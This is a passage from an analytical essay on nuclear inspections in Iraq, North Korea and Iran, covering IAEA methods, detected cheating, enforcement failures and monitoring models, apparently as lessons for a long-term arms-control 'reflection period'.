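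From August 1994 the IAEA kept a permanent team in Baghdad to watch for any revival of the weapons programme. The IAEA's *Quatrième rapport unifié du Directeur général de l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique* (1997), a progress report to the Security Council, records over 1,000 monitoring inspections by October 1997, most of them unannounced. Inspectors also tested Iraq's main rivers and lakes for radioactivity, with instruments sensitive enough to detect the isotopes used by hospitals. Such a survey covers a whole country without collecting any information about the people who live there.

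However, much of the remaining evidence came from people. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's banned weapons programmes, fled the country. Iraq expected him to talk, so it disclosed details of the crash programme first and handed over many documents on centrifuges and weapon design. It also let inspectors interview the relevant staff, whereas before it had usually offered them a single spokesman. Baute maintains that inspectors had broadly uncovered the programme before Kamel left. Even so, after four years with the right to go anywhere, they still did not know the full story of the plan for the safeguarded fuel.

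Iraq continued to volunteer very little information. In 1997, its officials told the IAEA that the intelligence service had played no part in secret purchasing. After the inspectors produced documents showing that it had, the officials said its role had been so small that they had forgotten it.

### The misuse of UNSCOM for espionage

Inspectors in Iraq depended heavily on governments for specialists, aerial photographs and tips from agents. Baute says governments shared much more intelligence once they saw that the IAEA could use it well and keep it secret. But a government that places people and equipment inside an inspection team can also use them for its own purposes.

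In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence services had put agents and listening equipment into UNSCOM's work and used them to intercept Iraqi military communications, apparently without the knowledge of UNSCOM's leaders. American officials replied that the eavesdropping had been meant to help inspectors find hidden weapons. Iraq had been calling the inspectors spies for years, and it now had a good argument for keeping them out. They had left in December 1998, just before American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days. Gudrun Harrer's history of the nuclear inspections, *Dismantling the Iraqi Nuclear Programme*, attributes the end of the inspections to the politicisation of the process.

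In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), whose staff worked for the United Nations and were no longer on loan from governments. Its head, Hans Blix, wanted intelligence to pass only from governments to inspectors. This rule is reasonable but hard to enforce when the inspectors are citizens of the countries supplying the intelligence. Refusing all intelligence would have been worse, because the inspectors would have been about as ignorant as they were in the 1980s. The temptation to break the one-way rule would be greater during a reflection period, because monitors with access to the world's most dangerous laboratories could learn far more of value to a rival than inspectors could in Iraq.

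### A correct finding that changed few minds

Inspectors returned in November 2002, after nearly four years away. Cortright, Millar and colleagues (2003), in *UN Weapons Inspections in Iraq*, reported that UNMOVIC and the IAEA carried out more than 350 inspections in the first two months, had full access and found no banned weapons. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council that the agency had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear programme. He also reported that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic, and that the aluminium tubes which American officials had linked to centrifuges appeared to be for rockets. He asked for more time to finish the investigation. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

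The United States then sent its own search team, the Iraq Survey Group, which reported in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons and had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Its first head was David Kay, who had led the IAEA team that chased the calutron convoy. He said in early 2004 that "we were all wrong", although the IAEA had been right at least about the nuclear programme. Hymans (2014), a review of Harrer's book, credits the combination of inspections and economic sanctions with reducing the programme to nothing.

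Part of the reason why the finding persuaded so few of those who doubted it is a matter of probability. Let p be the chance that an official gives to a revived programme before the inspections, and d the chance that inspectors would find such a programme if it existed. Once they have found nothing, the official should believe that

chance of a programme = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose the official is initially 90 per cent sure that Iraq has a weapons programme, and thinks inspectors would have a 70 per cent chance of finding one if it existed. If they find nothing, the official's estimate should fall to 73 per cent. Somebody who started at 30 per cent would drop to about 11 per cent on the same evidence. If the first official believes Iraq hides things so well that inspectors would have only a 20 per cent chance of finding a programme, the estimate falls only to 88 per cent. To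 bring this official below 10 per cent, inspectors would need an almost 99 per cent chance of finding whatever was there.

Iraq's record affected both numbers. Its lies in 1991 made a secret programme seem likely, and its skill at moving equipment made a failed search seem uninformative. In the summer of 1991 Iraq had also destroyed much equipment and many documents without inspectors present. It did this to conceal what it had, but years later it could not prove that those items were gone. Inspectors dug in the desert to recover what they could. Many governments assumed that Iraq was still hiding every chemical and biological weapons item that UNSCOM could not account for, although a gap in the accounts can have innocent causes, as with plutonium in a factory's pipes.

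The inspectors' honesty about the limits of their work did not help them either. In 1998 the IAEA warned its members that some uncertainty was inevitable in proving that easily hidden things were absent. FAS's summary says it was prudent to assume that Iraq had kept documents and samples of important components. Such statements are accurate, but a government that already expects the worst can quote them to support its view.

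Baute puts much of the blame on the gap in inspections after 1998. With no inspectors to check their stories, defectors could embellish them, and even good satellite images could not show whether nuclear work was going on. He also admits that the IAEA had done little to publicise its earlier success. By 2002 many of the officials who had read its reports had changed jobs, and alarming statements on television carried more weight than technical papers. Shorter gaps did much less harm. After a 23-day absence in late 1997, inspectors made more than 40 inspections to re-establish what they knew, according to the United Nations' *IAEA Calls It 'Highly Unlikely' That Iraq Engaged in Proscribed Activities* (1997).

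The invasion might also have gone ahead whatever the inspectors found. In his memoir *The Age of Deception* (2011), ElBaradei recalls an Iraqi official telling him before the war that whatever Iraq did, "it is a done deal". In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Kelley (2023), who took part in the inspections, calls Iraq's extensive cooperation in 2003 a futile attempt to delay the invasion, and concludes more generally that other countries may not accept a successful disarmament even when inspectors have documented it. This matters for a reflection period because, if all went well, almost every report over many centuries would be that inspectors had found nothing. If some powers disbelieved those reports, they might attack an innocent party or rush to take the forbidden step before an imagined rival did.

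The Iraqi case makes inspection look more effective than the evidence shows. Harrer argues that the monitoring system could have contained an attempt to rebuild the programme. Saddam Hussein never made one, so nobody knows how quickly the system would have detected it. The inspectors also had rights that Iraq accepted only because it had lost a war, and sanctions restricted its imports throughout.

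### Completeness and the Additional Protocol

For twenty years, most people involved had assumed that the IAEA was entitled to check only what a state declared. Laura Rockwood, a lawyer who worked on safeguards at the agency for 28 years, disputes this in the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (2014). INFCIRC/153, the model safeguards agreement, gives the IAEA the right and obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in peaceful use, and its drafters had rejected a proposal to limit inspections to material the state had reported. Between 1991 and 1993 the agency's governing bodies affirmed that inspectors must check that a state's declarations are complete as well as correct.

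Inspectors had few means of carrying out this duty. They could demand a special inspection of an undeclared place, but this amounts to a public accusation, and the IAEA has very rarely tried it. In December 1993 the agency therefore started a two-year review of its methods, and after long negotiations its board approved the model for a new agreement, the Additional Protocol, in May 1997. Mayhew, in *Proactive or Reactive*, thinks the reform succeeded because the shock of Iraq had convinced governments it was needed and because the negotiators kept to technical questions.

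Besides its nuclear material, a state that accepts the protocol must report its uranium mines, its research on making or processing nuclear fuel, the factories that make centrifuge parts and similar equipment, and its exports of such equipment. It must also describe every building on a nuclear site, which Iraq never had to do at Tuwaitha.

Inspectors can then request what the protocol calls complementary access. They normally give 24 hours' notice, but when already at a nuclear site they can ask to see another building there on two hours' notice. Elsewhere they generally need a question or an inconsistency to resolve, and the protocol forbids them to check declarations mechanically or systematically. The host can use managed access to protect commercial secrets.

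Inspectors can also take environmental samples, which had worked well in Iraq. They wipe walls and equipment with a cloth, and a laboratory checks it for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. Enrichment plants release such particles even when their operators are careful, and removing every trace from a building is difficult. The proportion of uranium-235 in a single particle can show that somebody has enriched uranium nearby.

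Baute believes that with these powers the IAEA would have prevented most of Iraq's secret work at Tuwaitha. This seems right, since inspectors could have asked to enter any building there. It is less clear that the powers would have prevented the work at Tarmiya, a separate site with a cover story, which inspectors would have had no reason to visit without a tip or a suspicious purchase. Iraq could also have declined to sign the protocol, which is voluntary. Some governments had wanted to make it compulsory, but keeping it voluntary helped get it approved.

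About 140 states now have the protocol in force, though some with significant nuclear industries, including Brazil and Argentina, have long refused it. The IAEA's assurance about a state's undeclared as well as declared material is called the broader conclusion. *The JCPOA and safeguards* quotes a definition of it: the agency has found no indications of diversion or of undeclared material or activities. This is weaker than establishing that none exist.

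States benefit from this conclusion because more openness about the country as a whole can mean fewer visits to each of its plants. If the IAEA is satisfied that a country has no secret reprocessing plant, used fuel from its power stations is much less dangerous, because nobody there can extract the plutonium. Rockwood gives the example of a power reactor where inspections could fall from four a year to one.

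### The dispute over judging states as a whole

The IAEA used to assess each facility separately. Under what it calls the state-level concept, it now considers a country's nuclear activities together, works out how that country could most plausibly get material for a bomb, and concentrates its inspections on those routes. A country that mines uranium and has an enrichment industry needs different checks from a country with one small research reactor, and treating them alike would waste inspectors' time.

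Russia began to oppose the concept openly in 2012, and several other states shared some of its concerns. They feared that the IAEA would make political and subjective judgements about countries, and they wanted to know what information it would use and who had authorised it to do so. Some critics argued that inspectors may follow up signs of undeclared activity that come to their attention but have no right to look for them. Rockwood finds this disingenuous, because people who do not look for something are unlikely to find it. She cites a story that Blix, then the IAEA's director general, told in 1995 about a man who searches for his lost key under a street lamp because looking there is easier.

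Rockwood had run the legal side of these questions, so she was defending her own work, but her argument on this point is hard to answer. If inspectors could act only on signs that happened to reach them, they would be in much the same position as when Iraq built its programme. The worry about political judgement is more serious. A country with powerful enemies will attract more accusations, some of them false, and the events of 2003 showed that this risk is real. In 2014 the IAEA replied that it would use only objective factors relevant to safeguards and would stay within the terms of each state's agreement. That commitment limits how the agency designs inspections, but it does not ensure that governments supply honest information.

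The search for undeclared activities also leads inspectors to look at individuals. The PNNL interview lists attention to purchasing and the ability to talk to people in the programme among the main lessons of Iraq. An agency looking for a secret plant reads scientific papers and trade records, which name people. The people involved are still a small group of specialists and suppliers, far fewer than Bostrom's scheme would watch. In Iraq, inspectors identified them from captured payrolls and organisation charts. In a country where nobody has found a secret programme, the agency has no such documents and must decide for itself whose research and purchases to examine more closely.

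## North Korea, where cheating was detected and not stopped

The IAEA's inspectors, who had missed a weapons programme in Iraq for years, found contradictions in North Korea's official account within about two months of receiving it. In less than a year the agency had formally declared the country in breach, but North Korea still built nuclear weapons. In April 2026 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, estimated that it had a few dozen warheads (Euronews, 2026).

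North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, reportedly because the Soviet Union had made this a condition for supplying power reactors, which never arrived. It brought its safeguards agreement into force only in April 1992, nearly five years late (Fischer 1997, *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*). In May it declared a small home-built reactor at Yongbyon, two much larger ones under construction, and a "radiochemical laboratory" that was really a reprocessing plant. It also presented a little under 100 grams of plutonium, about an eightieth of a significant quantity, and said this was all it had separated at the plant, in a single campaign in 1990, from damaged fuel rods.

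### How the samples contradicted the declaration

The mix of isotopes in plutonium depends on how long its fuel spent in a reactor. Uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239. If the fuel stays in, some of the plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, and some of that becomes plutonium-241. North Korea had declared how long it irradiated the fuel, so the inspectors could calculate the expected mixture. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the plutonium they received did not fit the declared history.

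A different measurement gives the date of separation. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing strips out the americium, so a freshly separated sample contains almost none, and after t years

americium-241 / plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

Plutonium separated in the spring of 1990 should have had a ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 of about 11 or 12 per cent in the summer of 1992, ignoring the much slower decay of the americium itself. A ratio of 6 per cent would point to 1991, and 17 per cent to 1989. If there had been only one separation campaign, every sample should give the same date. Inspectors wiped surfaces near the glove boxes where staff purified the plutonium, because dust from an earlier batch would still give that batch's date.

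The waste provided a further check. Reprocessing leaves behind a radioactive liquid containing traces of plutonium, which should have the same mixture of isotopes as the plutonium product. They did not match. The physicist David Albright recalled that the waste in one tank did not even match the waste in another, which is hard to explain if all the liquid came from the same fuel at the same time.

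The IAEA concluded that there had been several campaigns, and therefore more plutonium than North Korea had declared. It could not work out how much more, because a gram and a kilogram from the same batch have identical isotope ratios. The agency said only that the missing plutonium might amount to "grams or kilograms". *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994), which combined the inspectors' findings with information from intelligence agencies, put the possible total at 6 to 13 kg, or from slightly less than one significant quantity to more than one and a half.

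To settle the amount, inspectors needed the rest of the waste. American satellite images showed two structures at Yongbyon of the kind used to store it. North Korea had declared neither and had planted trees to disguise them. Inspectors briefly visited one in September 1992 and saw a one-storey building under military control. Later information indicated that the building also had an underground floor, which nobody had shown them.

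North Korea's ambassador circulated its answers to all this in *Letter dated 21 March 1995 from the Permanent Representative* (Pak, 1995). North Korea claimed that the IAEA had used average figures for the reactor's fuel, when the damaged rods needed a separate calculation, and that the waste did not match because scientists had poured in a solution from a 1975 experiment. It also claimed that the satellite pictures were forgeries and that the two sites were ordinary military installations.

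The first two explanations have some basis. Damaged rods can differ from the average, and North Korea had told the IAEA in 1992 about small-scale plutonium work in 1975 and 1976. But an error in the irradiation figures would not change a date obtained from americium. Samples from the two buildings would have supported the explanations if they were true, but North Korea refused to allow any sampling.

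### The special inspection

On 9 February 1993 the IAEA, under Blix, asked for a special inspection of both sites. Fischer describes this as the agency's first attempt to use its right to special inspections at an undeclared place. The IAEA offered to discuss arrangements to protect military secrets, as long as inspectors could still take their samples. After seeing the satellite images, its board backed the request on 25 February. North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the treaty.

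The board found North Korea in breach on 1 April and referred the matter to the UN Security Council. In May, the Council voted 13 to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to "invite" North Korea to meet its obligations. In June, American negotiators persuaded North Korea to suspend its withdrawal one day before it was to take effect.

In 1994 the inspectors lost their other good source of evidence. The small reactor had first received fuel in 1985, and North Korea said it had since removed only damaged rods. Inspectors could have tested this by measuring how long the rods still inside had been irradiated. A shorter history than North Korea claimed would have meant that it had replaced the core and could have reprocessed the old one. The IAEA asked North Korea to unload the fuel in a way that preserved this information. North Korea instead unloaded it hastily that May, in such disorder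 that Fischer considers any reconstruction virtually impossible. Pak points out in his letter that cameras and two inspectors were present, and claims that later measurement was still feasible. But the cameras could only confirm that the rods had come out, and inspectors could not have recovered the rods' original arrangement even with a later right of access.

### What the freeze verified

In June 1994 the United States proposed sanctions, and North Korea repeated that sanctions would mean war. The former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and returned with the outline of a deal, which became the Agreed Framework that the two governments signed in October. North Korea would freeze its reactors and reprocessing plant and eventually dismantle them. In return, it would receive heavy oil, two modern power reactors worth about $4 billion, and steps towards normal relations. It did not have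 to open the two suspected waste sites until much of the reactor project was complete, which observers expected to take at least five to seven years.

The United States had in effect decided to accept uncertainty about the plutonium North Korea had already made in order to stop it from making more. The deal did stop production while it lasted. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2022) records that inspectors stayed at Yongbyon continuously from November 1994 to December 2002, watching five frozen plants. North Korea reprocessed no fuel in that time and stopped building the two large reactors.

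Inspectors could easily check that the plants stayed shut, but the freeze covered only plutonium production. On 4 October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of running a secret programme to enrich uranium. According to Harrison's *Did North Korea Cheat?*, Washington then declared itself no longer bound by the deal, it and its allies suspended the oil shipments on 14 November, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and resumed reprocessing.

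It is still unclear how far North Korea's enrichment work had progressed by 2002. North Korea never answered the IAEA's questions about it, and in 2010 it told foreign visitors to a centrifuge hall that it had begun building the hall only in April 2009. However, the IAEA has found signs that the country could make uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin, before 2001, and thinks it very likely that North Korea supplied some to Libya. This suggests that some preparation for enrichment was going on during the freeze, but it does not show that a working plant existed.

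In January 2003 North Korea withdrew from the treaty. It said that by the end of June it had reprocessed the 8,000 fuel rods that had sat in a pond under IAEA surveillance since 1994. It tested a bomb in October 2006, and seismometers abroad detected the explosion. Inspectors returned in July 2007 under a second deal, and North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower the next year, but it expelled the inspectors again in April 2009.

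### The view from outside in 2026

No inspector has returned since. The IAEA follows the programme through satellite images and published material, including North Korean propaganda. When state media released photographs of Kim Jong Un touring a centrifuge hall in June 2026, the agency compared them with satellite images and identified a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says* (2026), the agency's August report estimated that the building could hold up to 28 cascades, which are linked groups of centrifuges. The report also found that an annex at another enrichment site, Kangson, had begun operating. In November, Grossi told the IAEA's board that another extension at Yongbyon looked complete from the outside, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension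 complete* (2026).

These methods are good at finding buildings but reveal little about what happens inside them. The IAEA could not confirm how many centrifuges each cascade contained, how well they performed or how much of the time they ran, Financial News (2026) reported. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) cites a calculation by VERTIC, the London research centre, that the known plants could together produce about 375 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, or about 13 significant quantities at 90 per cent enrichment. This estimate depends on assumptions about machines that no outsider has measured, and it omits any undetected plants. South Korea's unification minister said in 2025 that the North was running four enrichment facilities, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility*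 (2026).

### After detection

The American strategist Fred Iklé (1961), in *After Detection – What?*, argued that a government tempted to cheat considers whether others will notice, what they will do about it, and whether it can keep its gains regardless. On this view, good instruments deter cheating only if a response is likely and likely to hurt.

North Korea fits his argument closely. The cheating was detected about two months after the declaration, the formal finding came after eleven months, and the Security Council's invitation came after a year. Production stopped after two and a half years, in exchange for payment, and nobody outside the country has established how much plutonium North Korea had made by 1992. More surveillance of ordinary people would not have helped. The evidence from tanks, cloths and photographs was good enough, and the violator was a government that already watched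 its population very closely.

Whether another response would have worked is disputed. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, a report for an American think tank, argue for pressure. They say that violators usually care more about cheating than enforcers do about stopping them, and that North Korea's rulers sought a compromise only under military threat. The timing in 1994 partly supports this, since Carter's deal came just after sanctions were proposed. But the deal also involved an offer, so the episode cannot show that threats alone would have been enough. An attack could have wrecked the reactor and the reprocessing plant, but it would have missed any plutonium whose location nobody knew, and it might have started a war within artillery range of Seoul. Koch and colleagues themselves call the price of enforcing compliance on Iraq by invasion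 enormous.

Others would say that the United States should have done more to keep its side of the deal. The modern reactors were due in 2003, but the consortium building them had finished only some of the civil engineering when it gave up in 2006. A government that doubts it will get what it was promised has a reason to keep another route to the bomb open. Still, North Korea seems to have been making centrifuge feed before the deal broke down, and faster construction might have left it with both the reactors and the bomb.

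North Korea stopped producing plutonium for eight years when the terms suited it, so the pessimistic view that nothing would have worked is too strong. Koch and colleagues lean towards that view. They cite the strategist Colin Gray's paradox that states can achieve serious arms control only when they do not need it. They also think it may be nearly impossible to deter a determined violator, though they admit that they studied only cases in which somebody had cheated.

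Those eight years are the main argument for the freeze. The larger question about its value is what North Korea would have built without it. Its 50-megawatt reactor was due for completion in 1995 and could have made 40 to 50 kg of plutonium a year. At that rate, it would have produced 280 to 350 kg from 1996 to 2002, or 35 to 44 significant quantities, plus whatever the 200-megawatt reactor added. North Korea might not have finished either reactor on time, so this is probably an upper estimate for the 50-megawatt reactor. Even a fraction of that plutonium would have been enough for a large arsenal by 2002. Critics at the time objected that the deal rewarded North Korea for stopping something it had promised never to do, and might encourage imitators. That is a fair complaint about the terms, but as Fischer notes, nobody seemed able to offer a credible alternative.

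### The exit clause

North Korea could leave the treaty without breaking it. Article X lets any member withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and the safeguards agreement lasts only as long as the membership. A state can therefore build up plutonium legally under inspection and then give notice, and when the notice expires, its promise not to build weapons and its duty to accept inspectors end together. In 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, treating its 1993 notice as having only a day left to run. The IAEA asked the treaty's members whether North Korea was still one of them, and its 2022 report still recorded no settled answer.

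Few states would sign without such clauses. But the clauses make a reflection period very unlikely to last, because one departure may be enough for an irreversible step. Suppose that nine states could take the step, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others. The chance that all nine are still members after a century is 0.99^900, or about 1 in 8,000. If the yearly risk were a hundred times smaller, the chance would be about 91 per cent after a century, but about 1 in 8,000 again after ten thousand years.

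Deleting the withdrawal clause would not do much by itself, because a government can turn inspectors away whether or not it has a legal right to leave. Requiring inspections to continue after a state leaves would help more, as would a notice period longer than the breakout time. Three months' notice is too short when a state can turn used fuel into weapon parts in one to three months.

Physical changes have held up better than promises. North Korea kept its small reactor and its reprocessing plant intact throughout the freeze, and the reactor was running again within about a month of the inspectors' departure. It never resumed work on the two large reactors, which by then had stood half-built for eight years, and by 2022 it was dismantling parts of the 50-megawatt site.

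## Iran, where close monitoring was won and then lost

The freeze in North Korea covered plutonium but left uranium enrichment unmonitored. In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on both in a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. The deal, called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, took effect in January 2016. Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, using 5,060 old centrifuges, and could keep only 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, which contains about 200 kg of uranium. It also filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete so that the reactor could not make plutonium. In return, the other parties lifted many of their sanctions.

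### What inspectors could watch

Under ordinary safeguards, inspectors took samples of the gas in an enrichment plant and waited for a laboratory to analyse them. At Natanz, Iran's main plant, the IAEA now fitted monitors to the pipes. Uranium-235 gives off gamma rays at a characteristic energy, so a detector beside the pipe can measure how much of it is passing, while pressure and temperature gauges are used to work out the total amount of uranium. The ratio of the two gives a continuous measurement of enrichment. Inspectors could also visit the plant daily.

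A secret enrichment plant would have needed centrifuges and uranium, so the deal extended monitoring to the supply of both. Inspectors were to monitor the production of rotor tubes and bellows, the fast-spinning centrifuge parts that are hardest to make, for 20 years, and to track uranium ore concentrate from the mills onwards for 25. To enrich uranium secretly, Iran would have had to evade both sets of controls.

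Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, and the deal set a time limit on disputes about access to undeclared places. Iran had 14 days to satisfy the IAEA. If it did not, a commission of the eight parties had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran then had three days to comply. Five votes were enough for a decision, so Russia, China and Iran together could not block one. Critics thought 24 days was long enough to clean up a site. A cleanup is unlikely to hide enrichment, which leaves uranium particles behind, but computer work on weapon design might leave nothing to find.

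The IAEA (2025) put the cost of this monitoring, including the Additional Protocol, at €10.4 million a year, about a fourteenth of its regular budget for safeguards worldwide.

### How the limits bought a year

The negotiators wanted Iran to need at least twelve months to produce enough uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months before the deal. The estimate rests on separative work, the standard measure of enrichment effort. If a plant turns a mass F of feed into a mass P of product and a mass W of waste, with uranium-235 fractions f, p and w, then

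work = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

Making 1 kg of 90 per cent enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 193 units of separative work, if the waste still contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235. A significant quantity is about 28 kg at that enrichment, which takes 5,400 units. Iran's permitted centrifuges each produced roughly 0.85 units a year, or 4,300 in all, so they would have needed fifteen months to make that much. Starting with the permitted stock of 3.67 per cent enriched uranium would have shortened this to about a year. Inspectors at the plant every day would probably have noticed within days, leaving other governments most of the year to respond.

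From January 2016 the IAEA reported every quarter that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. Twice that year Iran's stock of heavy water exceeded its 130-tonne limit by less than a tonne, and Iran shipped the excess abroad.

### From the American exit to the loss of the cameras

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions, objecting that its limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles. The limits did have end dates, and the Security Council resolution endorsing the deal, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), was to lapse after ten years. But Iran had not broken the deal, and it stayed within the limits for another year. In mid-2019 it began to exceed them openly, and because the monitoring continued, inspectors could measure each step.

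In February 2021 Iran ended the extra monitoring and stopped applying the Additional Protocol, under a law that its parliament had passed after assassins killed a leading nuclear scientist. Some cameras kept recording, but Iran held the footage and offered to release it only if sanctions ended. That September, Grossi told the IAEA's board that the agency's confidence in maintaining continuity of knowledge had "significantly further declined" (quoted by Crisis Group). The most serious gap was at Karaj, a workshop for centrifuge parts. Iran agreed to let inspectors restore surveillance there and then refused them entry, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). In June 2022 Iran removed 27 cameras from its nuclear sites.

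Meanwhile Iran had begun enriching uranium to 60 per cent. Nearly all the work needed to reach weapons-grade 90 per cent is done by that point, because most of the effort goes into removing the first large share of uranium-238. Going from 60 to 90 per cent takes only about 2.2 separative work units per kilogram of product if the waste is left at 20 per cent, or about 62 units for the 28 kg needed for one bomb. At about five units a year each, 170 of Iran's newer centrifuges, which would fit in a small building, could do this in four weeks. In July 2024 the American secretary of state put Iran's breakout time at one or two weeks.

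### The strikes and the shutout

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because Iran had failed for years to explain signs of nuclear material at undeclared sites. Israel attacked the next day. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. The IAEA assessed that the attacks affected seven declared facilities that had held nuclear material, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow.

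Some inspections resumed. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures in Cairo in September, and by November the IAEA (2025) had inspected many of the undamaged facilities. But on 20 November the board passed another resolution demanding information, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Accounts of what they hit vary, but the IAEA's June report to its board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), describes satellite images that showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main plant at Natanz, damage to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr power reactor, and severe damage to a heavy-water plant at Khondab. The agency does not count the Khondab plant as a nuclear facility because it holds no nuclear material.

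A settlement seemed close in the summer. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported on 24 June that the two governments had signed a 14-point memorandum and that inspections would go ahead. The Iranian news site Tabnak later published a Persian text of the IAEA's November report, which dates the signature to 17 June. The memorandum was an agreement in principle that left the handling of the enriched uranium to a final deal, which the two sides had yet to negotiate. One method would be to dilute the uranium in Iran under IAEA supervision. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July, and Iran announced countermeasures later that month.

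In September the board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. When the board met again in mid-November, inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the preceding quarter. Iran had refused them access even to the Tehran research reactor, which the 2025 strikes had not damaged.

### What satellites cannot restore

When the bombing began, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, containing about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. The other 8 kg was an estimate of recent production, so the last figure before inspectors lost access was slightly uncertain.

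Inspectors have lost continuity of knowledge because they can no longer check their seals and cameras, so these measurements describe only the past. Iran may have left the uranium where it was, moved it, or enriched some of it further, and the bombs may have buried or scattered part of it. The IAEA has no specific evidence for any of these possibilities.

Satellites are of limited help because they cannot identify what is in a vehicle. They have shown regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran stored much of the uranium, and Grossi said in October 2026 that there was no indication of Iran trying to rebuild the damaged plants, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The whole 440.9 kg of uranium would weigh about 650 kg as solid uranium hexafluoride and take up about 130 litres, less than a bathtub. The cylinders need more room, partly to keep the uranium safely spread out,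 but a few lorries could carry them.

Satellite monitoring also requires knowing where a site is. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a fourth enrichment plant, in Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit the next day. The attack prevented the visit, and Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*, relays a Reuters report that the plant's precise location is still unconfirmed.

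If Iran readmitted inspectors, they could weigh and sample the uranium and compare the result with the 2025 figures. Some of it might be under rubble, and a missing cylinder could have been destroyed in an explosion or stolen. The centrifuges would be harder to account for. Inspectors have had no access to the workshops that make them since February 2021, so they have no recent count to compare with, and the machines contain no uranium until somebody uses them. Iran could hand over complete production records, but inspectors would have few independent ways to check them.

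### Iran's accusation and the Western reply

Iran argues that inspections under threat of attack would help the attackers. In February 2026 it told the IAEA that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and its mission in Vienna claimed in November that inspectors' information could be used for targeting. Iran has also accused Grossi of passing sensitive details of its sites to the United States and Israel, according to Savage Minds' *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, says the agency cannot demand access to bombed sites until it condemns the bombing. In a report by Iranian state media, Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), Iran's ambassador says the West is blaming the victim.

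Murphy (2026) reported for Reuters in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the November meeting. They had set out their reasons in September, in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). They accepted that safety concerns had disrupted inspections, but pointed out that the IAEA saw no current technical or safety reason to stay away and was ready to return at short notice. Like Grossi, they also maintained that a state may not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The Jewish Press editorial *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) goes further and calls transparency the surest protection against attack.

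Nothing in the public record shows that the IAEA gave anyone targeting data. Western governments had known the locations of Natanz and Fordow for many years, and had announced Fordow's existence themselves in 2009. Still, Iran's fear has some basis, because American intelligence used the inspections in Iraq for its own purposes. In November 2026, The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* also reported that the State Department was offering a $20 million reward for information on Iran's nuclear work. Grossi responded by telling Iran that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information. The editorial's claim also fits poorly with June 2025, when inspectors were visiting Iranian sites almost every day until the bombing started. Its defenders could correctly answer that Iran was already hiding much by then.

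### Coe and Vaynman's trade-off

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer a general explanation for disputes of this kind. They argue that states refuse to limit weapons because inspectors would see things that help an enemy attack. The usual explanation is that states fear secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman reply that a state could remove this fear by letting inspectors go everywhere.

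Their model has a state that might arm and a rival that might respond with force or with more weapons of its own. Suppose that in each period a secret effort costs the first state k and succeeds with probability λ. Success would leave it better off by G than being punished, and monitors notice an unsuccessful effort with probability τ. The deal saves both sides the cost of arming and fighting, and S is the part of this saving that the rival can offer as a reward and later withdraw. Leaving out a discount for delay, secret cheating does not pay if

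[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

The state loses the reward if it succeeds, because the new weapon then becomes known, or if it fails and the monitors notice. With made-up values of S = 1, G = 5, k = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, monitors need a 33 per cent chance of noticing. A state that can get the weapon faster must be watched more closely, so doubling λ to 0.2 raises the required chance to 88 per cent.

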